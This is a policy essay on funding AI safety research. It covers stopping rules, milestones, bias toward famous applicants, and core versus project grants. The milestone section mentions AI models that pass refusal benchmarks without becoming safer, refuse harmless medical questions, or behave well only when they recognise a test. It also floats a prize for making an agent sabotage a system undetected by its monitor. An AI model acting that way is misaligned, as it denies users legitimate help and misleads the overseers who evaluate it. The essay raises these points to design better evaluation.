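ARPA-E had no rule that ended a project automatically, and its project ratings suggest this was sensible. About 39 per cent of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. A red project stayed red the next quarter 66 per cent of the time and improved the rest of the time. By a rough calculation, stopping every project after two red quarters in a row would have ended about one in four projects, including some that later recovered.

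In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to study how it managed risk. Directors changed timetables especially often, and they reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that had their budget or time cut were less likely to produce short-term research results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that an agency can take big risks when it chooses projects and then limit its losses by managing the projects actively.

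That is plausible, since directors seem to have cut the weaker projects. But a cut can also ruin a good project. If a team hears in March that its money will stop in June, its members may spend the spring looking for jobs. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Short-term results also would not show whether a director had ended a project that would have mattered ten years later.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

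In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money and spent nearly all his effort on the third. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Capecchi thinks the NIH would have stopped funding him if the evidence had not come in time.

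In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether scientists take more of these gambles when their funder is patient. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that funds people instead of projects. Its investigators usually receive five years of support and can change direction at any time. To renew their support, they submit their five best papers and a short plan. Those who fail the review get two more years of funding while they look for another funder. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years, and the money stops if the NIH does not renew it.

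The institute's first review is lenient. The institute dropped 15.5 per cent of investigators at that point, and how much they had published made no clear difference to the decision. At the second review, it dropped 28 per cent of those who remained, and publications counted for much more.

#### Who the investigators were compared with

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They used prize winners because the investigators were already outstanding when the institute chose them, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would prove little. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed money from the NIH or other funders. The researchers left out 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, and gave more weight to prize winners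 who resembled the investigators in their earlier papers, NIH funding and other characteristics. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

By this measure, the institute's support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 per cent. Investigators also moved to newer topics and failed more often, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work. The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and the gap opened only after four or five, so a funder that judged the scheme by its highly cited papers in year three would have concluded that it achieved nothing.

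The extra failures are the best reason to believe that the institute's terms changed how scientists behaved. If it had merely picked scientists who were about to succeed, they should not also have had more failures. But its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to take risks anyway. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up, so they could not compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, as Howell did.

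Money is another possible explanation. The institute's budgets were generous, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. The institute's investigators also received detailed feedback from eminent scientists. The study therefore supports the whole package of money, time, freedom and advice, but does not isolate the effect of the long terms. Its subjects were also an elite, and less exceptional researchers might make worse use of the same freedom.

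### Can both approaches be right?

ARPA-E and Howard Hughes differ less in practice than in their formal rules. ARPA-E usually gave struggling teams more time, and the share of projects it ended early was smaller than the share of scientists Howard Hughes dropped at their first review. These shares are not strictly comparable, because every ARPA-E project ends after a few years anyway. Neither funder stopped work just because an early result was disappointing.

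Azoulay and colleagues note in their paper on the ARPA model that the two funders also differ in who directs the exploring, with scientists in charge at Howard Hughes and programme directors at ARPA-E. An ARPA-E project with tight milestones is one experiment in its director's search. This works only if the director's job is safe when projects fail. Otherwise she will choose projects that cannot embarrass her. A second National Academies review recommended this year that ARPA-E adopt performance measures that reward risk-taking (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*).

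The £20 million example suggests that staged funding is better than full grants when an early review can identify promising work. Expert attackers may find out within weeks whether a piece of software resists them, so an early review would be informative. A theory of how AI systems acquire goals may look much the same after a year whether it is right or wrong. The result of a review at that point would be close to random, and staging would then back half as many promising approaches as full grants. A funder should schedule the review for when it expects the evidence to arrive, which for theory may be after three years or more.

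In the meantime, a short call every few months is enough to check that the problem is still neglected. The team does not have to prove that it is close to an answer.

### What a milestone should ask for

A good milestone in safety research produces useful knowledge even if the team's idea is wrong. Four kinds of milestone do this fairly well, though a team could meet any of them without learning much.

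| Milestone | Example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A question answered either way | Find out whether a method that detects deception in one AI model also works on another | The team picks a question with an obvious answer |
| A replication | Repeat another group's experiment on two newer models | The team copies the original so closely that it repeats its mistakes |
| A tool that others use | Two outside groups use the team's software in their own research | Friends try it once as a favour |
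| A negative result published | Explain, with data, why a training method failed | The team gives up too early |

Funders often neglect negative results. The review that Lowry describes also recommended that ARPA-E share more of what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

Anyone can check a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, but the score can rise without the model becoming safer, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team promises to raise its model's refusal rate on a public benchmark of 1,000 dangerous requests from 80 to 99 per cent. It trains the model on thousands of requests written in the same style, and meets the milestone when the model answers only 10 of the 1,000 instead of 200. But the model may answer as often as before if a user rewords a request or spreads it over several messages. It may also have learned to refuse every question about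 viruses, including a doctor's. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave well only during it.

Scores are still useful evidence, especially if someone outside the team runs the test, keeps the questions secret and counts how many harmless requests the model refuses. AISI could do this, since it already tests models. But a funder should not make the next payment depend on a score that a team can raise without solving the problem.

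Before the work starts, the funder should write down what it will do after each possible result at a milestone. If it would continue the project whatever the result, it can drop the milestone. If the funder pays in arrears, as AISI's Challenge Fund does, a small non-profit that cannot pay salaries after a missed milestone will promise only what it is sure to deliver. It would be better to pay in advance and make one serious funding decision a year.

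### Who decides to stop, and how much notice to give

ARPA-E's programme directors can recommend ending a project, but the head of the agency makes the funding decisions. This division is sensible because the programme director knows the work best but may be reluctant to admit choosing badly. A funder without programme directors could have the grant's manager make the recommendation and two outside experts review it.

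A new director might also want to end her predecessor's projects. The National Academies found no sign that a change of director made early endings more likely at ARPA-E, where 70 per cent of projects changed director at least once. But they had only 25 early endings to study, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The grant agreement should list the grounds for stopping. It is reasonable to stop if the team is not doing the work, if someone else has answered the question or soon will, or if continuing would be dangerous. Unwelcome results and a minister's dislike of the recipient should not be grounds for stopping.

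The US Department of Energy has recently shown the damage that unexplained cancellations can do. According to BlueGreen Alliance's *One Year of Trump Administration and Congressional Attacks on Clean Energy Jobs* (2026), the department announced that it was cancelling 321 awards worth $7.5 billion the day after the 2025 government shutdown began, and published no criteria for judging them. BlueGreen Alliance campaigns for clean-energy jobs, so it is not a neutral source. Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo* describes conditional awards to more than 60 other projects that the department would neither confirm nor withdraw. This can be worse than a refusal, because a waiting team does not know whether to hire people or let them go.

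Congress has since barred the department from ending an award merely because it no longer fits the agency's priorities, according to the EFI Foundation, an energy think tank. Such a ban protects researchers from a change of government, but it could also prevent an agency from stopping a project when AI companies are about to solve the same problem. A funder could keep the power to stop projects for that reason if it had to explain its decision and give staff paid notice.

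Few public funders could afford the two years' notice that Howard Hughes gives. In the £20 million example, 30 of the 40 trial teams do not receive a full grant. If each has two people and costs £20,000 a month, giving them all three months' notice costs £1.8 million. The government can then afford eight full grants instead of ten, and backs about 2.5 promising approaches instead of three, which is still better than awarding full grants without a trial. It could avoid the extra cost by holding the review in month nine of a twelve-month trial, but reviewers would then see three months' less of each team's work.

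The funder should also keep paying teams that pass the trial until it decides whether to fund them further. The Alignment Project took about five months to choose its winners, and a two-person team would spend £100,000 in that time.

It should also set aside the money for the full grants before the trials begin. ARPA-E commits the whole cost of a project from a single year's budget, because Congress might give the agency nothing the next year. If AISI ran a set of trials and the next round did not follow, as seems to have happened twice before, the government would have paid for information it could no longer use.

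### When to pay for results instead

A funder that offers a prize or pays for results does not need a stopping rule, because it pays only for success. Manso, who worked on the Howard Hughes study, has argued in theoretical work that short-term rewards for performance suit improvements to known methods, while exploring new ones requires patience. ARPA-E had not used prizes when the National Academies first assessed it.

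A prize for solving an expensive problem attracts few entrants, because teams that fail must cover their own costs. Suppose a government offers £1 million for solving a safety problem, and each attempt costs £200,000. A team can expect to gain only if its chance of winning is better than one in five, so no more than about five equally good teams have a financial reason to enter. A non-profit with only £100,000 cannot enter, however good its idea.

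Prizes work best when an attempt costs little and the result is easy to check. For example, a government could pay £50,000 to anyone who gets an AI agent to sabotage a test system without being detected by its monitor. Outsiders would search for weaknesses that a benchmark misses. An unclaimed prize would be only weak evidence that the monitor was safe, since the best attackers might not have tried.

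Payment for results also suits replications, because the funder can describe the work exactly and agree a price in advance. The funder should pay the same fee whether or not the replication confirms the original finding.

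## How can funders avoid capture by prominent founders?

Milestones and stopping rules limit how much a funder spends on a weak project, but they apply only after the funder has chosen whom to back. If it keeps choosing the same few well-known people, the whole programme can end up following their interests and theories. Lerner's examples of capture mostly involve people exploiting weak rules or political connections. A famous scientist who founds an AI safety group may gain a similar advantage without trying to.

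Prominent founders can capture a funder in three ways. Reviewers may defer to a famous name, people who win an early grant may find it easier to win the next one, and the experts who advise a funder may also apply to it for money. Researchers have measured the first two fairly well, but there is much less evidence on the third.

### Reviewers and famous names

The economist Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on it, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

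| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |

The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation did not mention an author, so the name cannot have affected who agreed to take part. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the paper's information was new and that its data supported its conclusions, although everyone had read the same paper. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author improves opinions of the work. The reviewers had little reason to flatter Smith, since their reports were anonymous.

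This was one paper in one field, and few pairs of authors differ so much in fame. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias …*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. Neither had much effect on the ratings. Both results may be right, because a prestigious university is weaker evidence about an author than a Nobel Prize is.

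In computer science, which is closer to AI safety, the evidence points towards some bias. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computing conferences with 21,535 published articles in total. Newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. *The present and future of peer review* describes an experiment at another computing conference, where reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

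Grant reviewers probably rely on names even more than journal reviewers do, because a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. The AI Security Institute asked applicants to the Alignment Project for their names, links to their professional profiles and their team's five most relevant pieces of past work. One of its five criteria was whether the team had the expertise and track record to deliver. Most funders ask for similar information, so reviewers can usually see who proposed the idea they are scoring.

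### Early winners

Scientists who already have recognition tend to receive more of it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. The effect is hard to measure because successful scientists may simply be better. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) addressed this problem by studying a Dutch scheme that ranked recent PhDs and gave those above a line an early-career grant of €250,000. The study compared applicants just above the line with those just below it, as Howell did with American energy firms.

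Applicants who narrowly won a first grant were more likely to win a mid-career grant later than those who narrowly lost (26 per cent, against 10). Over eight years the winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the losers, more than twice the losers' total. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent, against 19). Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the first grant does not seem to have made the winners measurably more productive.

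Part of the gap arose because only 40 per cent of losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of winners. Among those who did apply, about 25 per cent of losers and 44 per cent of winners succeeded. If losers had applied as often as winners and their success rate had stayed the same, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 per cent, closing nearly a third of the gap. The rest may have arisen because reviewers were impressed by the first grant, or because winners had more time to write a good second proposal.

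The Dutch figures are probably at the high end. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line, 20 per cent of early winners and 18 per cent of early losers later won a grant. Early winners applied more often, but the study found no consistent sign that reviewers gave them better scores. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, so the comparison is rougher than the Dutch one.

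Repeat winners are often good at the work, as defenders of repeat SBIR winners argue. But a long list of past grants is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because one lucky grant may have helped a group win some of the later ones. In AI safety, many groups are now receiving their first public grants, and some of the applicants they beat may have been just as good.

### When a star scientist dies

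A leading scientist can also shape a field just by being in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, with similar subfields whose stars survived.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published nearly 9 per cent more. Within five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Judged by citations, the extra papers were unusually good. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had hardly published in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions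 but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a towering figure, not because the stars controlled the money. Only three of the 452 stars sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels in the five years before their deaths, and another three edited journals. The surge of outsiders after a star's death was also much larger for the most eminent stars. The stars' collaborators may have had more direct control. In subfields where more of them had recently sat on grant panels, there was no sign of a surge by outsiders. This last result comes from a small part of the data and does not establish cause and effect.

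If outsiders choose not to apply, a fair panel won't bring them in, because it can only judge the applications it receives. A funder would have to invite them.

The study is less clear about whether the dominance of stars does harm overall. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they wrote fewer papers in the subfields they had come from. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, and point out that gatekeeping may help a new field by letting people build on shared assumptions and methods. AI safety is a new field, but nobody yet knows which of its assumptions are right, so agreeing on them early could be a serious mistake.

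### The case for backing well-known founders

A funder that ignored track records would lose useful information. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) tested what matters to investors in very young companies. AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors, sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 active investors. It randomly varied whether each email included information about the founding team, the company's progress, or the investors already leading its funding round. The average investor responded strongly to information about the team but not to the other two kinds.

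Investors who knew the industry well enough to judge the product responded just as strongly to the founders as those who did not, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Bernstein's explanation is that they could assess the idea themselves but still needed someone able to carry it out. The same is true of a safety proposal, since a plan to retrain a large AI model is worth little if nobody on the team has trained one.

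The experiment measured investors' responses to emails, and a capable team need not be famous. The average investor also paid little attention to who else had invested. A grant panel could likewise look closely at what a team has built or published and ignore which prestigious grants it holds.

Well-known names also help an organisation grow. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues found in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?* that job seekers showed more interest in a start-up, especially an early-stage one, when AngelList told them it had a top-tier investor. A famous founder probably attracts staff similarly, though the experiment did not test that. This matters to safety groups because they compete with AI companies for engineers. A government that refused to fund famous founders would lose some of the people best able to build new organisations.

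### The Alignment Project's advisers

Few people know AI safety well enough to advise a funder, and many of them work for organisations that might want its money. The UK government lists seven advisers to the Alignment Project. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board. The other three work at American universities or research institutes, and their colleagues might also apply for funding.

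Bengio is the clearest example of overlap between advisers and grantees. The UK government named him as an adviser when it launched the Project on 30 July 2025, six weeks before applications closed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that Bengio's organisation, LawZero, was among the first 60 grantees.

The advisers' role is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute says on the Project's website that they will "guide the direction and research focus", while ministers have described the Project as "led by" the board. Neither phrase means that the advisers choose the grants. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an assessment panel recommended grants and a selection board made the decisions.

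AISI also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. But its application guidance does not name the panel's members or explain what happens when an adviser's own organisation applies.

These documents contain no evidence that Bengio influenced LawZero's award or that AISI broke its own rules. LawZero may well have won on merit. Its grant was also less than 4 per cent of the fund, since AISI has said that no award exceeded £1 million. AISI could remove most of the remaining doubt by briefly stating whether any adviser saw or scored the proposals, and who stepped aside from which decisions.

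Such a statement would not cover the advisers' influence on the research questions. An expert who helps write a call for proposals will naturally include the problems she thinks are important, and her own group is probably working on them. Funders want experts to do this, but a narrow call could give an adviser's organisation a large head start. The Alignment Project's two main questions were so broad that they can hardly have favoured one group.

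### Remedies and what they cost

Funders can reduce the risk of capture in various ways. Nobody seems to have tested any of them in AI safety funding, and for several there is little evidence from other fields.

#### Hiding names in the first review

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers score an idea before they know whose it is. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, removing the name eliminated most of Smith's advantage and part of Inoua's disadvantage, judging by rejection rates. AISI could do this easily because its first-stage form already has a separate box of up to 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, which reviewers could read on its own. Those who liked the idea would then see the names and judge whether the team could carry it out.

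Anonymity made reviewers a little harder to recruit. Of the researchers who replied, 39 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31 per cent when it named nobody. A journal would therefore need about a quarter more replies to find the same number of reviewers, although the difference might be negligible for a funder that pays its reviewers.

A bigger problem is that reviewers in a small field will recognise some proposals even with the names hidden. Anyone who follows AI safety could identify LawZero's Scientist AI from a two-sentence description. Hiding names would still stop reviewers from marking applicants down for being unknown.

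Funders could also hide the list of past grants from reviewers at every stage, as Bol and colleagues ask them to consider. Reviewers would lose little information, because they could still see the papers and software those grants paid for.

#### A ceiling and a reserve

Capping the share of funding any one organisation can receive would limit the damage if reviewers still favoured a famous founder. A 10 per cent cap would have limited each organisation to £2.7 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The evidence of diminishing returns suggests that a funder with a cap would usually lose little research, though it might occasionally have to turn down the best team for an expensive experiment. The funder could allow exceptions if it published its reasons.

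Deciding what counts as one organisation is harder. A large university may have ten teams that barely know each other, while one founder may run several non-profits. AISI did not limit how many different applications one organisation could submit. A ceiling would work better if it applied to everyone working under the same leader. AISI already requires applicants to declare money from other funders, so it could take that money into account as well.

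A funder could also reserve money for first-time applicants, perhaps a fifth of each round. Howell's finding that grants helped firms without earlier awards the most supports this. Too few newcomers may have good proposals, so any money left over should go back into the main fund. First-time status should depend on the people involved as well as the legal entity, because otherwise a famous scientist who set up a new non-profit would count as a newcomer.

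It is just as important that promising newcomers apply again after being rejected. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to being funded, which costs almost nothing. AISI told applicants in advance that it would not give individual feedback to those it rejected. It rejected some 700 at the first stage, too many to write a page to each, but it could have sent a single line to the best 50 of them. Canada's health research agency goes further and gives bridge grants to some applicants who narrowly miss. Traag and colleagues found a weaker Matthew effect there than at most of the other funders they studied, and think the grants may be one reason.

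#### Recusal and published conflicts

An expert whose group has applied for funding should not score any applications in that round. The usual rule only requires her to leave the room when the panel discusses her own application, but all the applicants compete for the same budget. If there is money for 60 projects and hers is ranked 61st, she gains by marking down any of the 60 above it. She could still advise on the research questions before the call opens, as long as the funder discloses her role.

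The rule should be milder for recent co-authors and former colleagues, who could sit out only the proposals in which they have an interest. Azoulay and colleagues give some reason to apply the rule to them, since a star's collaborators on grant panels may keep outsiders away. The number of reviews lost depends on how well connected the reviewers are. If each of seven reviewers sits out one proposal in five, a proposal gets between five and six reviews on average. If each sits out half, the average falls to between three and four, and the best-known applicants might have no specialist reviewers left.

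After each round, the funder should publish the panel members' names, their interests and the decisions they stepped aside from. This would not prevent bias, but it would let outsiders look for it. Some experts may refuse to serve if applicants can find out who judged them, so the funder should not publish individual scores.

A complete ban on applications from advisers' organisations, though simpler, would have forced AISI to choose between Bengio's advice and LawZero's application. A field with so few experts can't easily do without either.

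#### New directors and outside reviewers

Programme directors at ARPA-style agencies leave after a few years, which limits how long one person's friendships and theories can shape a programme. Azoulay and colleagues provide some indirect support for this approach. They found that after a star scientist died, activity rose most in subfields where the star's own school had already been losing momentum. A change of leadership may therefore help most when one group has been in charge for too long.

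The funder loses experience each time a director leaves, and a new director needs time to design a programme. A director on a fixed term also has to find another job, possibly with an organisation she has funded. The funder could bar directors from joining a grantee for a year, but that would put off some candidates for a post that is already hard to fill. Advisory board members should have fixed terms too, which would cause less disruption because advising is a part-time job.

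Reviewers from other fields have fewer friends and rivals among the applicants, but they may not know which ideas have already failed. A cryptographer could tell whether a planned proof was plausible without knowing that two other groups had tried it and failed. Outsiders who cannot judge the work may also have more reason to trust a famous name, so it is best to use them in the review that hides applicants' names. One outsider on each panel of three would probably be enough to challenge the specialists without outvoting them.

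#### Ministers and end dates

A founder with access to a minister may be able to bypass the expert panel that assesses grants. Ministers should therefore set a programme's budget and broad purpose and leave the choice of grants to experts. If a minister does overrule them, the government should publish the instruction. AISI is part of the science ministry, so it would be sensible to put these rules in writing. The evidence for keeping ministers out of grant decisions comes mostly from case histories like Lerner's. Ministers may also be less willing to defend the budget of a programme they cannot direct.

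Lerner describes how people who live off a bad programme lobby to keep it open. An end date helps because the programme closes automatically, and they have to make a case for restarting it. Eight to ten years would be reasonable, since even the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. A review should take place about two years before the end, and grantees should give evidence to it but not write it. If the programme closes, the funder should pay existing grants to the end of their term, so that teams that did good work don't lose their salaries because of the programme's failings.

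## Should governments fund projects or whole organisations?

When a project grant ends, the team still needs salaries and an office. A government can leave the team to look for another grant, or it can fund the whole organisation. It can also set up a temporary organisation to build one thing, or employ the researchers in its own laboratory.

| Arrangement | What it does well | How it tends to fail |
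|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Answers a defined question, then ends without anyone having to close it | The team has to follow an old plan, and may break up if the next grant is late |
| Core funding for an independent organisation | Lets managers change direction and keep good staff | A weak organisation can live on its reputation for years |
| Focused research organisation, which is temporary and has one technical goal | Builds a tool or dataset that needs a full-time team of engineers | The goal turns out to be wrong, or someone else reaches it first |
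| Government laboratory | Handles secret work and large shared facilities | It answers to too many officials, and is hard to reform or close |

Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's $32 billion programme of outside research until 2025, argues in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?* that handing out many small project grants wastes everyone's time and that block grants to institutions could fund more breakthroughs. This is compatible with the evidence that modest sums per researcher work well, because an institution can divide a block grant among many small teams. The institution, rather than the government, would then choose the teams.

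### The case for funding organisations

*Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Reinhardt, 2022), written for a joint project of the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes the case for funding whole organisations. Its main argument is that whoever designs the research should control the money, because researchers learn things they did not know when they applied. For example, a safety group might win two years' funding to study how a particular kind of AI model hides its intentions, and after three months developers might stop making that kind of model. A group with a project grant would have to ask its funder for permission to study something else, whereas core funding would let its managers reassign the staff that week.

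Reinhardt wanted the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to spend $100 million a year for ten years on five to 15 independent organisations, or roughly $7 million to $20 million a year each. The NSF would set a very broad aim, let the organisations decide how to pursue it, and judge the results afterwards. To qualify, an organisation would first have to raise money from philanthropists, and the government would then add between one and ten times as much, depending on the number of donors.

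Reinhardt calls this quadratic matching. In the usual formula, the total, including public money, is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. Four donors who give $1 million each bring the total to $16 million, while one donor who gives $4 million attracts no public money. Reinhardt, however, would match even a single donor's gift one for one. The aim is to stop one rich donor from steering the programme, which would be useful in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the philanthropic money. But a donor could get round the formula by sending gifts through several funds, so officials would have to trace each gift to its original donor.

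An independent board would give each organisation a letter grade every year. An F, or three Ds in a row, would end its funding. After five years and again after ten, the board would identify the best performers, and up to two of them would receive $50 million a year indefinitely. Reinhardt thinks philanthropists would give more readily if they knew an organisation could continue after their support ended.

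The paper's evidence is thin. Reinhardt lists four cases in which privately managed research did better than government-managed research, but two involve rocket and fusion companies that hope to sell something. Another is Fast Grants, a private scheme that paid for Covid-19 research while the NIH was still asking for proposals. Fast Grants gave money directly to researchers, so its success supports making decisions quickly rather than funding organisations. The Howard Hughes study is better evidence that freedom helps, but it tested freedom for individual scientists. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that receive core funding with similar ones that receive project grants.

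### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

An altered form of the idea has since attracted a lot of money. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed 25 independent research organisations called X-Labs. Each would have received $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. That December the NSF announced a similar programme called Tech Labs, for full-time teams working outside the usual academic structures. In May 2026 the NSF renamed it X-Labs and promised $1.5 billion over ten years. Two months later, in *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), the White House urged other agencies to support "mission-driven research organizations" and more flexible grants.

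Even at the lowest rate, Watney's 25 labs would cost $1.75 billion. The NSF's money would pay for four to 21 labs of the size Watney had in mind.

The NSF also kept more control than Reinhardt had wanted. It chooses the topics and pays when a team reaches its milestones, while Reinhardt's organisations would have had no fixed deliverables. An X-Lab has much less say over which goal to pursue than over how to reach it, so the programme is closer to a set of very large ARPA-style projects than to core funding. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum components. In September the NSF added AI for physical systems and previewed two more, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None of the five is AI safety. The NSF also wants technology that private investors will take over, which would exclude most alignment research even if AI safety became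 a topic.

Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, previously helped set up the American AI safety institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In an interview for *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Russell said that each winning team would start with a "phase zero" of about nine months, in which it has to make some technical progress and work out what kind of organisation it should be. The NSF does not appear to have named any winners by the start of December 2026, so there are no results yet.

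*Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026) answers several critics of the programme. The economist Pierre Azoulay, who led the Howard Hughes study, doubts that government is the right funder for expanding independent labs. Others fear that universities will lose money, or that such independent labs will not be properly accountable. Correa replies that X-Labs takes about 2 per cent of the NSF's research budget, all of it from the directorate that Congress created to try new methods. That should reassure universities for now. Correa accepts that the difficult part of accountability is still to come, and suggests that the public should at least be able to see what the NSF funded and what each lab produced.

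### Focused research organisations

X-Labs grew partly out of focused research organisations. *Focused Research Organizations* (Marblestone and colleagues, 2025) describes these as non-profit start-ups that each tackle one bottleneck in science. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* says they last about five years and work towards measurable technical milestones. Reinhardt put the cost of one at $50 million over its life.

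Focused research organisations suit work that is too much like engineering for a university and too unprofitable for a company. A professor gains little from having a doctoral student spend four years making software reliable, because the student needs papers to get a job. A focused research organisation can hire professional engineers instead and close when they have finished.

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who co-wrote the article, founded the non-profit Convergent Research in 2021, and it has launched ten of these organisations with philanthropic money. According to Correa, the organisations have made the largest map yet of which drugs act on which biological targets, a world atlas for a method of removing carbon dioxide with seawater, and a way of studying proteins at one twenty-seventh of the previous cost. Correa has championed the model since 2020, and does not compare these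 results with what universities might have done with the same money. But outsiders can check much of this by seeing whether other scientists use the maps and the cheaper method.

Britain may soon have an example, as Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* invites scientists who live in Britain, or would move there in 2026, to propose one. The University of Glasgow is studying whether the model would help British research, but its partner in the study is Convergent's British arm, which has an interest in the result.

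In AI safety, this funding model would suit a tool that many groups need but none has time to build. For example, an organisation could make a library of AI models with deliberately hidden faults, so that researchers could test whether their methods find the faults. The funding model would suit theoretical research poorly, because nobody can set a numerical target for understanding why AI models deceive.

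Five years is also a long time in AI. The non-profit that ARIA planned to fund with £18 million would have been much like a focused research organisation. ARIA's call for proposals invited new founding teams, or existing organisations willing to create a separate non-profit, to take on one whole research agenda. ARIA cancelled the award because AI companies were likely to do much of the work anyway. If it had chosen a winner a year earlier, it would have had to deal with an organisation that had staff and a lease but very little reason to continue. A government that sets up a similar body should agree at the start how the body would be closed early if necessary, and set aside enough money to pay the staff while they look for other jobs.

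### Why core funding is hard to withdraw

Core funding is harder to end than a project grant, which lapses unless someone renews it. Core funding tends to continue until someone stops it, and because stopping may close the organisation, its staff, trustees and supporters will all argue against it.

Reinhardt's grades would not solve this. An organisation that received two Ds, then a C, then two more Ds would never have three Ds in a row, and could keep its funding for the full ten years. Yearly grades also come too early to identify the best organisations, since the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. A fixed five-year term with one serious review in the fourth year would work better. If the organisation failed the review, it would have a year to find other money or close.

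Failure is also harder to see when a government funds a whole organisation. A funder that pays for a single project will know if it fails, but an organisation with a dozen projects can report only the two that went well. The funder could ask for a list of everything the organisation started, including what it abandoned and why. Abandoned projects should not count against the organisation, because the freedom to drop a bad idea is the main reason for giving core funding.

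Core funding favours established groups too, since a newcomer has no record to judge. Reinhardt's matching rule would make this worse in AI safety by requiring an organisation to win over philanthropists first, although his plan would also let researchers petition for a group that has no donors. A simpler solution is to let a group qualify for core funding by doing good work on one or two ordinary project grants.

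Cost limits how much core funding a small programme can offer. Supporting one organisation at £2 million a year for five years takes £10 million, more than a third of the Alignment Project's whole budget. A cheaper compromise is to add a flexible sum to each project grant. An extra 20 per cent on a £450,000 grant would give a team £90,000 to follow up a surprising result or pay someone between projects. If the team wasted that money, the government would lose much less than it would on a failed organisation.

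### AISI as a laboratory and a funder

American scientists disagree about whether government laboratories can do the work that people now want new organisations to do. In *Debate* (Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana, 2026), Jordi Cabana defends the Department of Energy's National Laboratories as a home for research that is too complex for one professor's grant and too risky for a company. Dan Recht and Ben Reinhardt reply that the law limits the laboratories' self-directed research to about 6 per cent of their budgets. Each director also answers to the contractor that runs the laboratory, a local government office, and the departments that sponsor the work. But Recht and Reinhardt accept that the laboratories are useful for running huge facilities and for research too sensitive to do anywhere else.

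Some AI safety research is sensitive in the same way. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon produces details that nobody should publish. Companies may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to a government body than to a university. Together, these are a good reason for Britain to have AISI, whatever the government decides about outside grants.

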